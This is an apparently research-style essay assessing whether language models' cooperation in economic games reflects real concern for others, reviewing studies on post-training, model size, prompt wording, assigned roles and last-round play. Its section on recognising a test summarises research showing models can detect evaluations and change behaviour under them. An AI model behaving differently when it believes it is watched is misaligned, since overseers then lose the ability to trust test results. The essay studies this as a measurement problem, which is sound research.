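| Common resource | Take less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
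| Donation | Pay to benefit two other players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for something everyone then enjoys | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Average cooperation fell in all five games and in a version of the trust game. Most of the drop came with instruction tuning. Cooperation should have risen if post-training simply made models nicer.

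The one exception was the traveler's dilemma, where post-training made the models more cooperative. In this game, two players each claim an amount, and the one with the lower claim gets a bonus at the other's expense. Both do well if both claim a lot, but each is tempted to claim slightly less than the other. On a scale from the lowest claim (0) to the highest (100), base models averaged about 40, and models from the two later training stages averaged 67 and 62.

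The base models also probably didn't cooperate out of anything like generosity. In the donation game, the combined benefit to the other players ranged from 2.4 times the donor's cost down to 1.1 times, but base models donated 53% to 54% of the time regardless, which is close to chance. They weren't choosing at random in every game, since they joined the assurance project 87% of the time. Still, some of what looks like lost generosity may be models learning to respond to the payoffs. In the public goods game, for example, contributions by instruction-tuned models fell from 43% to 34% as contributing became more expensive, while those by base models barely changed.

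Self-play may have exaggerated the differences. When a model defects slightly more often, so does its partner, a copy of the same model, and each may then retaliate. This could explain why longer histories reduced cooperation more after post-training. When Liu and colleagues increased the visible history from two rounds to 40, cooperation in the six games with a cooperative and an uncooperative option fell by about 1 point for base models, 8 points after instruction tuning and 11 points after the last stage.

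Later training can also raise cooperation. The team followed the Nemotron-Cascade family through seven stages of training and found that a late round of reinforcement learning on following instructions made the model more cooperative in both one-shot and repeated games. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on a small dataset could produce either a "rational" or a "moral" player. Both players started from the same model, so the difference between them came from the fine-tuning.

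The effects of instruction tuning also vary between models outside economic games. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared open models before and after instruction tuning in situations where a personal preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Tuning made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to allow the preference, but made DeepSeek's and Mistral's models more likely to favour the norm. Post-training procedures can thus shift behaviour in different directions, so the result depends on which ones a developer used.

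### Does post-training make models more human?

Two large studies measured how well base and post-trained models predict what people do. Like Aher and colleagues' simulated responders, these predictions don't show how the models themselves would play. But the results are relevant to whether human feedback makes models' behaviour more human-like, as Bini's team and Gu both suggested.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. It tested how well each model predicted 10,050 human decisions, using the probability the model gave to each option. The decisions came from repeated bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, and from repeated matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Base models predicted people's decisions better in 213 comparisons, and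 post-trained models in only 22.

In one-shot games the result was reversed, with post-trained models winning 57 comparisons and base models 14. The advantage also changed within the repeated bargaining game, where post-trained models were usually better in the first round and base models were almost always better from the second round onwards. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training helps when people behave as norms or standard theory would suggest, and hurts when people bluff, retaliate and respond to the history of the game.

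They call this a "normative bias", but the term covers two biases that can conflict, one towards behaviour people approve of and one towards textbook solutions. They argue that human raters reward cooperative and fair answers. Yet they also find that post-trained models' predictions in one-shot games are closer to the Nash equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect. The two biases would therefore have opposite effects on a model's generosity in that game.

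The base models' advantage over post-trained models in repeated games was larger for bigger models. In bargaining, for example, the difference in correlation with human choices rose from 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. So the effect of post-training depends on the size of the model.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of behaviour. Its dataset contains nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. In three model families, base models predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison.

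Newer base models in the Qwen family were more human-like than older ones, but the loss from instruction tuning also grew, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Both effects are small. A trend across finished models would combine the gain from better pretraining with the loss from post-training.

The loss isn't inevitable. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from psychology experiments, and it predicted people's responses better than its base model did, even on new tasks. Here, too, the effect depended on what the developers trained the model to do.

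Post-training is therefore a likely reason for the changes Affonso found, but this evidence doesn't establish what happened between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. Both are closed models without a public base version, and Shapira and colleagues had to exclude such models for that reason. Knowing that a developer used reinforcement learning from human feedback wouldn't be enough, because the effect depends on which answers the developer rewarded. Outsiders would need the training data, the reward model or the intermediate versions to trace a change in cooperation to its source.

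### Size within a family

Comparing models of different sizes within the same family is another way to look for an effect of capability. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports contradictory results even among Alibaba's Qwen models. In the last round of a public goods game, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters contributed everything, the 14-billion model contributed half, and the 32-billion model contributed nothing. In the older Qwen2.5 family, contributions rose from 48% at 7 billion parameters to 79% at 14 billion.

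The Qwen3 models improved with size in a separate game that measures strategic depth. Their choices became steadily closer to people's, and the largest model came closer than any other in the study. Over the same increase in size, however, the family went from full generosity to none in another game. Some of these results may come from as few as three runs, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

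*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) combines several model families in one regression. The regression predicts how close a group came to a Pareto-optimal result, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Size was the strongest predictor, and the score fell by 0.051 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Family still made a difference after accounting for size. Google's Gemma 4 and the open OLMo models were the most cooperative, and Granite 4 and Nemotron were the least. Reasoning models did no worse than others.

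This contradicts Affonso on two points, since he ranks a model's size as less important than its developer and suggests that larger models within a generation cooperate more. The two studies use different games, models and scores, and each of these differences can greatly affect the results. For example, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 19.9% of the time in Affonso's ten games, but *The Memory Curse*, by Liu and colleagues, found that it cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when it answered without written reasoning.

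### A design that would isolate capability

To isolate the effect of capability, researchers could take one family of base models in at least four sizes, all trained on the same text, and give every size the same post-training, with the same data and rewards. They would keep the base versions for comparison. Using the same post-training matters because developers sometimes train their small models to imitate their large ones, in which case size and training change together.

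Every version would play the same games against the same opponents. These could be fixed strategies such as tit for tat, provided that each model meets each strategy equally often. The dictator game would be worth adding because differences between opponents can't affect its result. Researchers would also need to use the same prompts throughout, because a change of prompt between two sizes could easily obscure the effect of size. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, rewording the instructions for a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first reduced GPT-4o's cooperation after a defection from between 86% and 100% to 8% or less.

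Base models are hard to test because they may never choose an option. Shapira and colleagues dealt with this by ending the prompt with the beginning of a structured answer, so that the natural next word was one of the options. Without that structure, the total probability that base models gave to the valid options fell from about 90% to below 10%. Measuring these probabilities also avoids the need to interpret what a base model writes next.

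Another difficulty is that post-training can change capability. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers trained further on economic problems. This training raised its accuracy on test problems by 14.7 percentage points, and the model also reached the Nash equilibrium more often in games it hadn't been trained on. These results don't show whether the model played differently because it had become better at economics or because it had learned to give the answers economists expect. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing two kinds of post-training that lead to similar benchmark scores but reward different treatment of other players.

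Existing studies each cover only part of this design. *Coopshift* compares base and post-trained models in the same games, but at only one size per family. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* compares sizes but doesn't include the base versions. Shapira's and Binz's teams make both comparisons, but they test models' predictions of human behaviour rather than the models' own choices. Chan and colleagues came closest to the full design, using GPT-3. They found that size made a difference only after instruction tuning, but their tuned models didn't all have the same training.

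Researchers could run the full experiment on open families such as OLMo, whose developers publish the stages of training. Only the developers could run it on the most capable closed models. Published comparisons also go out of date quickly. The newest models Affonso tested are Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the open models in *Coopshift* are older still. Cooperation changed considerably between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, so newer versions released since mid-2026 may also play differently.

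If generosity rose with model size in base models and under every kind of post-training, that would be good evidence that capability is a cause. If it rose with size only when post-training rewarded generosity, and fell when post-training rewarded winning, capability would instead be strengthening whatever the developer had trained for. The GPT-3 results are compatible with the second possibility.

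## Whether the games measure a model's preferences

The argument's third premise is that a model's play expresses a stable preference for outcomes that are good for others. A model may instead give half its money because it misinterpreted the rules, because of the prompt's wording, because it is playing a role, or because it is reproducing what people did in the same experiment, as described in its training data. It may also have detected that it is being tested, and it loses nothing by giving.

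Any of these distortions would make a generous choice hard to interpret, but only one that changes with capability can create a false trend. If every model gave 20 points too much, the difference between weak and strong models would stay the same.

Suppose two models would both always defect in the prisoner's dilemma if they understood it. The stronger model always understands the game, but the weaker one understands it only 20% of the time and otherwise picks at random. The weaker model then cooperates 0.8 × 50% = 40% of the time, and the stronger one never does. If both would instead always cooperate when they understood the game, the weaker model would cooperate 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60% of the time, and the stronger one always would. Better understanding could therefore make the stronger model cooperate less or more than the weaker one, even though both have the same preferences.

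### Understanding the payoffs

The simplest check is to ask the model to calculate each player's payoff. Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, did this in dictator games with GPT-4o and open models from four families. In one version, both players start with $100, and the dictator gets another $100 and may give money to the other player or take it from them. If she takes $20, she ends with $220 and the other player with $80. Llama 3.1 70B calculated the payoffs correctly in 96% of trials, more often than the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, while Qwen2.5 7B did so in 5%.

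Ma analysed only the trials with correct payoffs. This is sensible, but it leaves about one in twenty of Qwen's trials, which may not be typical. For example, the payoffs are easier to calculate when the dictator transfers nothing, so the remaining trials could over-represent selfish choices.

A model can also pass a comprehension check without being able to use what it understood. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a game in which the right action depends on what the player and a teammate know. The seven weakest models answered a factual question about the scene correctly in at least 175 of 180 trials. But when the researchers spelled out the relevant information in the prompt, six of the seven still didn't consistently choose better actions.

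Changing the payoffs is a more demanding test, because a player who understands them should usually change how it plays. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf had twelve open models respond to ultimatum offers of between 10 and 50 points out of 100. He then changed the rules so that refusing gave the responder 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who cared only about her own points would now refuse any offer below 40. Only a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model of the twelve with special training in reasoning, set its minimum at 40. Two others moved their minimums part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction.

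Qwen3-8B accepted all 540 offers under either rule, even offers of 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing. Bin Tareaf treats this as a failure to respond to the situation, but it could also be altruism. If the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal, refusing is worth 40 points to the responder. Accepting an offer of *s* points is worth *s* + *w*(100 − *s*) if she values each of the proposer's points at *w* of her own, so she accepts even 10 points when *w* is above one third. A responder who cared about the total would also accept every offer, since the players get 100 points between them if she accepts and only 40 if she refuses.

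Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 are clearer failures. They refused nearly every offer under the usual rules, including equal splits, which even a very envious responder should accept. Such refusals would raise a model's score for punishing unfairness even though they have nothing to do with fairness.

Mistakes of this kind should become rarer as models improve, which can create a false trend. They probably explain part of the change in the GPT-3 ultimatum experiments. But a larger model doesn't always understand a game better. Under Bin Tareaf's changed rules, Qwen3-14B came closer to the selfish limit than Qwen3-32B did. Comprehension also explains less about recent models. Affonso found that models with similar strategic skill cooperated at very different rates.

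### Wording and social setting

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) tested how consistent models' choices are when a game is reworded. It described each of seven games in 40 ways, changing the story and style but keeping the payoffs the same.

For each model, the study used some of the descriptions to fit a simple rule that predicts the model's choices from the payoffs. It then compared this rule with one fitted directly to the model's choices under a description that had been held back. The measure of the difference is 0 if the two rules do equally well by any standard and 1 if they differ as much as possible. Averaged over four models, it was 0.052 for choices between lotteries, 0.464 for the public goods game, 0.480 for the ultimatum game, and 0.525 for both the dictator game and the trust game. Wording therefore mattered most in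 the games researchers use to measure concern for others.

Very small changes to a prompt can have large effects on how a model plays. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, had eight models play the dictator game with ten neutral wordings of the instructions. Most models usually split the money equally, and DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely did anything else. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the prompt used "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin" for the currency. Each model had to convert its own free-text answer into amounts, so some of the variation may come from errors at that step.

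Einwiller and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's message. The system prompt from DeepSeek's product made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, but Claude's had little effect. Gu's results for consumer chatbots may therefore partly reflect their system prompts.

Bin Tareaf found that listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 85% to about 27%, and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40 percentage points. But across the games he could test statistically, presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing what the prompt told the model, or how it had to answer, had a significant effect in 56 of 111.

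Some of the information researchers add is a good reason to behave differently. Most of the models in Ma's experiments gave more to a friend, or to a stranger they would meet afterwards, than to a stranger they would never meet. People do the same, and we don't conclude from this that they have no preferences. Dong and colleagues prove that an aligned model must behave identically under every description with the same payoffs, but their proof assumes that the person judging the model cares only about the payoffs and that there is a single best way to act. Someone who thinks friends deserve more would reject the first assumption. It is much harder to justify behaving differently because of the order of the options or an abbreviation.

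Lorè and Heydari (2024) tested models on the same games in four social settings. According to *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024), the players were two chief executives, two industry leaders discussing the environment, two colleagues competing for a promotion, or two friends seeking a compromise. GPT-3.5's choices varied with the setting. GPT-4's choices depended mostly on the structure of the game and were more extreme. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always cooperated when the players were friends and never did in the other three settings.

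Since GPT-3.5's cooperation rates were less extreme, a study that used only the friends would probably have found that cooperation rises with capability, while one that used only the chief executives would have found that it falls.

It is unclear whether sensitivity to wording generally shrinks as models improve. Dong and colleagues found no advantage for size, with an average sensitivity of 0.328 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.308 for the 8B version. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the overall average from 0.373 to 0.326 but raised sensitivity in the ultimatum game by 0.093. DeepSeek-R1 did well in the three games they gave it, but those were lotteries and strategic puzzles rather than games about sharing.

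### Instructed roles

Experimenters can also change a model's play by telling it what sort of person it is. Phelps and Russell gave three versions of GPT-3.5 one of 15 short descriptions of a person, such as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless equities trader. The descriptions did not mention the payoffs. The models then played the dictator game, and six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against partners who always cooperated, always defected or played tit for tat. The control group got a blank description or a neutral one such as "You are a helpful assistant."

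| Role | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

A sentence or two of description changed the average gift by up to 41 percentage points. That is about twice the largest difference Li and Shirado found between a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart, though they tested different models.

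The rest of the prompt also gave the model a goal, which in the dictator game was stated as "The object is to earn money for yourself". This may be why the control group gave so little. A model that keeps everything may be following the instruction rather than showing a selfish preference. If more capable models follow instructions better, they would give less under such a prompt, even if their preferences were the same.

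Describing a person's background affects a model's choices less predictably than describing her motives. Ma gave each simulated dictator a random age, income, occupation and personality type, among other traits. Higher income made dictators played by Llama and Gemma more generous, but made those played by Phi-3 and Qwen less generous. Llama 3.1 405B responded as people do to 10 of the 14 factors that Ma compared with human studies, and GPT-4o to only two.

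More capable models do seem better at playing an assigned role. Phelps and Russell note that in Horton's early experiments, role prompts changed the choices of the newer GPT-3 models but not those of older ones. In their own data, the newest version of GPT-3.5 cooperated at least 75% of the time in the altruistic role, whoever the partner was. The two earlier versions cooperated less when the partner was uncooperative.

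This could create a false trend even in experiments that don't assign a role, because developers train most models to act as helpful assistants. A stronger model may look more generous only because it plays that role better. Phelps and Russell go further and deny that a model has any character of its own beneath its roles. A role that a model plays almost all the time could count as its character for practical purposes, but a preference that a user can replace with one sentence is too unstable to support the argument from generous play.

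### Recall of published experiments

Researchers often disguise a game to try to stop a model from recalling published results, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did with the prisoner's dilemma. But a disguise also changes the wording, which can affect play for reasons unrelated to recall.

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the payoffs so that the remembered answer no longer earns the most. In Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game, a responder copying typical human behaviour would refuse offers below about a third of the money. When refusing pays 40 points, a selfish responder also refuses those offers, and both accept offers above 40. Only offers between roughly 30 and 40 can therefore distinguish recall from calculation. In the original experiment, each model received offers from another copy of itself, and seven of nine models never faced an offer in that range, so he switched to a fixed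 list of offers.

Qwen3-32B's behavior looks the most like recall. Under the changed rules, it refused offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, which were also less than the 40 it could have had. But slight altruism would also fit these choices. In the formula above, a responder that weighted the proposer's points at about 0.10 to 0.14 would accept 33 and refuse 30.

Three of ten models defected in the last round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma even when they had no incentive to do so. This is a better sign of recall, because last-round defection is a familiar result in the human experiments.

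If models mostly repeated published results, though, their contributions in the public goods game should fall from round to round, which is the best-known pattern in that game. In Bin Tareaf's human benchmark, contributions start near 50% of each player's money and fall to about 15% by the tenth round. Eight of eleven models were close to the human figure in the first round, but none was in the last. Only one model's contributions fell, and seven models' contributions rose. In the dictator game, most of Ma's models gave either nothing or half, whereas human gifts are much more spread out. The models may remember that an even split is the normal answer, but they don't reproduce the human data in detail.

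More capable models could rely on recall more, because larger models can presumably store more of what they read, or less, because models that reason better have less need for it. Recall would bias a model toward sharing if it remembers reports of human experiments, and toward defecting if it remembers textbook solutions to the same games.

### Recognising a test

A model might also behave well because it detects that someone is testing it. In many economic games, the prompt makes this obvious. Li and Shirado's prompts begin "You are participating in a game", and Phelps and Russell introduce their game as a study of investment choices. Weak and strong models get the same prompt, but a strong model may be better at predicting which answer the researchers hope to see.

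Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that models can often recognise tests without such an announcement. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several earlier findings. Frontier models asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use do much better than chance. Strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of being in a test changes its behaviour on safety tasks, but the size and direction of the change vary between models. Adding or removing written remarks about testing has at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

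Models' written remarks about testing are an unreliable measure of whether they have noticed a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that frontier models very rarely mention being tested, but warns that the rate of such mentions is only a lower bound on how often they are aware of it. Asking models directly is also unreliable. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers gave models criminal instructions and asked whether the situation was real. GPT-5.2 answered that it was a test in seven of ten runs, but the transcripts showed that models treated the question as a clue that they were being tested.

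The evidence on whether evaluation awareness increases with model size is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it does across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, sampled more sizes within each family and found that the trend was uneven or reversed. Both results concern signs of awareness inside the model, which Manek found were consistently stronger than the signs in its behaviour.

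None of these studies is about economic games. The nearest evidence comes from *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, which found remarks about testing in cooperation tasks, but the effect of those remarks is unknown. If larger models noticed tests more often and gave more when they did, generosity would falsely appear to increase with model size, but neither assumption has good support in these games. Researchers could test whether models give more when they notice a test by comparing an announced game with an ordinary work task that has the same payoffs.

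### Nothing at stake

Human giving is good evidence of concern for others because the giver loses money. A model has no money to lose, so its gifts don't provide the same evidence. Einwiller and colleagues list an absence of self-interest among the possible explanations for the equal splits they found, along with biases from training and a reliance on fairness as a safe answer. A player who didn't care about money might well choose half because it is the obvious split.

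Many models change their offers when the sum or the other player changes, so they don't treat the imaginary money as meaningless. But they may be playing the role of someone who wants the money. Tasks that give the model real work to finish can be more informative, especially if they show whether a model that doesn't help is unable or unwilling to.

The lack of stakes is the same for weak and strong models, so it can't produce a trend on its own. It could contribute to one if stronger models were more likely to dismiss the points as fictional or to treat them as a score to maximise.

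### Human play has similar problems

People's choices in the laboratory also depend on how experimenters present the game, for example on whether the recipient is a friend or a stranger. Ma cites two studies of whether these choices predict prosocial acts in real life. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) found no link, and Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) found a modest correlation. Economists still use these games to study social preferences, so it would be unfair to dismiss the evidence from models just because it has the same weaknesses.

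This is a good reply to anyone who expects a model to act identically in every setting. It is less convincing for effects as large as the 58-point drop after two options were reordered. Economists also don't have to rely on the games to show that people care about one another, because there is plenty of evidence outside the laboratory, but for a model the games may be a large part of the evidence.

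The reply also weakens the argument's fourth premise, that a preference shown in games carries over to real tasks. If people's play predicts their conduct elsewhere only modestly or not at all, there is little reason to expect models' play to be a better predictor, since it depends on many of the same things and also on the wording of the prompt.

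## Cooperation that pays and concern for others

A player can cooperate because she cares how the other player does, or because cooperating will earn her more. If she expects to meet the same partner again, or if a rule penalises defection, both motives often lead to the same choice. The best evidence of concern for others therefore comes from situations in which cooperating wouldn't earn her more.

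The last round of a repeated game is such a situation, because nobody can reward or punish what a player does in it. An enforceable contract, by contrast, can make cooperation profitable even for a wholly selfish player. A third kind of test lets a player help another without reducing her own payoff. A selfish player has no direct reason to give or refuse such help, so even slight concern for others should be enough to make her give it.

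### The last round

As explained earlier, selfish players who know which round is last have no reason to cooperate in any round. Economists call this reasoning backward induction because it starts from the last round and works back to the first. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3, 1, 5 and 0), players who follow it earn 10 points each, instead of the 30 they would each earn if both always cooperated.

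The argument requires each player to be certain that the other is selfish and reasons in the same way, so even a small doubt can undo it. Suppose a selfish player thinks that her partner probably always defects but might play tit for tat, starting with cooperation. If she always defects, she gets 14 points against tit for tat and 10 against the defector. If she instead cooperates until her partner defects, and defects in round ten regardless, she gets 32 points against tit for tat and 9 against the defector. She risks 1 point to gain 18, so cooperating at first is worthwhile if the chance of tit for tat is above 1 in 19, or about 5%.

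A selfish partner can take advantage of this by acting like a tit-for-tat player. This keeps her cooperating, and he loses that benefit as soon as he defects, so a reputation can sustain cooperation between two selfish players until close to the end of the game. Affonso cites this argument, which Kreps and colleagues published in 1982, to explain why some models cooperate for nine rounds and then stop.

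The table shows how often some of his models cooperated in three of the ten rounds, averaged over his cooperation games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
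| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. A selfish player facing tit for tat would also defect only in round ten, because this earns her 32 points, while cooperating throughout or defecting from round nine earns 30. Most of Gemini's cooperation therefore looks strategic. The Gemini 3 models' explanations also often mentioned trust and reputation through round nine, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect". Some of this behavior may be a remembered pattern, however, since Bin Tareaf found three models that defected in the last round even when they had no incentive to.

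Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, whereas people typically cooperate in 10% to 20%. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for this model, something it pursues for its own sake. The model's explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. But he acknowledges that such models may instead simply not be inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

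The rival explanation fits the figures well. The published percentages correspond to cooperation in 40 of 72 games in round nine and 41 of 72 in round ten, so Opus seems to have treated the last round like any other. In general, it mostly copied its partner. If 59% of its partners cooperated in round nine and it responded at its usual rates (92.8% after cooperation, 4.5% after defection), its cooperation rate in round ten would be

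0.59 × 92.8% + 0.41 × 4.5% ≈ 57%

Copying would also explain why its cooperation fell from 100% in round one to 71% in round two, since some of the fixed strategies it played against start by defecting.

On the other hand, defecting in round ten takes very little induction. A player only has to notice that it is the last round, and Affonso's prompts state both the current round and the total. A model that does well in games of strategy could almost certainly work this out. If Opus recognised that defecting would earn it more points and still cooperated, it wasn't simply trying to maximise its score. That still wouldn't show that it cared about its partner, because a model indifferent to its own score could continue a cooperative pattern for no particular reason.

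The comparison with people is also less favourable to Opus than it looks. Human subjects play against other people, many of whom start to defect towards the end, so a person who reciprocates will cooperate less too. Opus played only against fixed strategies, several of which, including tit for tat, cooperate to the last round if their partner does. The human figures are for the prisoner's dilemma, while the model figures combine several games.

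These results don't show that cooperation in the last round rises or falls with capability. The cooperation rate rose from 32% to 59% between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, stayed at zero between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and was almost zero for the older GPT-4.1. Only Anthropic's models cooperated often in the last round, which again suggests that training matters more than capability.

A one-shot game is a better test of concern for others than the tenth round of a repeated game, because the model has no earlier moves to copy. With extended thinking, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Later Claude models may behave differently, and much depends on the goal the prompt gives them.

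### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether changes to the rules could make models cooperate even when the prompt told each of them to maximise its own points. They used four social dilemmas:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 points each and mutual defection 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.
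- In the public goods game, three players each have 1 point to keep or contribute. A contributor gets back half of what she puts in.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers set a price between $2 and $5. They get $5 each if both choose $5, but a seller who undercuts to $4 gets $6. Repeated undercutting leads to $2 each.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust another $4 to a partner. The partner decides, without seeing her choice, whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, they get $10 each. If she invests and he keeps everything, he gets $20 and she gets nothing.

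The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the older GPT-4o. When they played each game once under the ordinary rules, all except GPT-4o consistently defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

Defection here is weak evidence of the models' preferences, because they were in effect prompted to defect. GPT-4o's cooperation isn't good evidence of kindness either, because in some cases it worked out which action was dominant but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

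Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of rule. With repetition, the same players meet again after each round with 80% probability and can see the last three rounds. With reputation, each player gets a new partner every round and sees that partner's record. With mediation, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan they know in advance. With contracts, players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

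Repetition gives selfish players a reason to cooperate only if they don't know which round will be the last. Otherwise, backward induction would lead them to defect in every round. If there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, a game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose a selfish player's partner will cooperate until she defects and will then defect for good. If she always cooperates, she gets 2 points a round and can expect 10 in total. If she defects from the start, she gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, so she can expect 7 in total. She does better by cooperating, as she would with any chance of continuing above 50%.

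A mediator can solve the prisoner's dilemma in a single round if it cooperates for both players when both delegate to it, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 points by delegating too, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Delegating is never worse than choosing a move directly, whatever the other player does.

Contracts change the payoffs directly. Suppose the two players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. The table shows each player's points before and after the agreement.

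| Choices | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 each | 2 each |
| One cooperates, the other defects | Cooperator 0, defector 3 | Cooperator 2, defector 1 |
| Both defect | 1 each | 1 each |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 point more by defecting if there is no contract, and 1 point more by cooperating if there is one. Any payment above 1 point would have made cooperation the dominant strategy. The contract adds no points to the game, because the cooperator gains what the defector pays. A selfish player would also want to sign it, since she can then expect 2 points instead of 1.

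The models had to write the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves. Each model proposed one, the models voted, and they played under the winning proposal, although each player could still reject the contract or decline to delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever anyone else chose, as did 94% in the public goods game.

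The next table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, averaged over the four games. A score of 0% is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rule | All six models equally common | After selection for high payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not tested |
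| Reputation, with records of the partner's past partners | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common over 1,000 steps. Under the ordinary rules, this selection removed the more cooperative models, and payoffs fell across the population. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the same selection removed models that cooperated too little to earn the available gains, and cooperation became nearly universal.

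Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players could sustain full cooperation under each kind of rule, although one of the two reputation variants needs a weaker definition of equilibrium. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, since players can refuse to delegate or sign anything. The differences in score therefore reflect how well the models used their opportunities. The order of the middle scores is uncertain, because the team ran each combination of models only three times and the results varied considerably between games.

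Success under a contract does not show whether a model cares about others, because a selfish model, an altruistic one, and one with no preferences that was following its instructions would all cooperate. The models' written reasoning mostly fits the instructions. When GPT-5.2 classified this reasoning, the most common reasons were the models' own payoffs and the strategic equilibrium, while dislike of inequality and conformity to social norms almost never appeared.

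GPT-4o's results also show that the rules can determine the direction of a capability trend. It cooperated more than the newer models under the ordinary rules, but it often failed to delegate when a mediator was available and sometimes defected under contracts. Compared with the newer models, then, cooperation appears to fall with capability under the ordinary rules and rise with it when mediators or contracts are added. Both results would follow if newer models were simply better at earning points when told to.

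Some results don't look like a sound calculation of self-interest. A selfish player has less reason to protect her reputation when the game is likely to end soon, yet under the reputation rules the models cooperated more when the chance of another round was lower. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Under repetition, however, changing the chance of another round between 70% and 90% made little difference, as one would expect from selfish players, since that whole range is above the 50% threshold.

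Claude's results under contracts are also ambiguous. It earned 56% of the gain from cooperation on average, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114%. A share can exceed 100% because contracts can move points between players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Its low score might reflect generosity, but a selfish player who bargained badly would also score low.

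### Help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tests ten copies of the same model working for a fictional company over 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks and needs four pieces of information for each, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who has what. Agents can request and send as much information as they like for free, and a sender keeps its own copy. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits and nothing for helping others. But the prompt tells every agent to maximise the whole group's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

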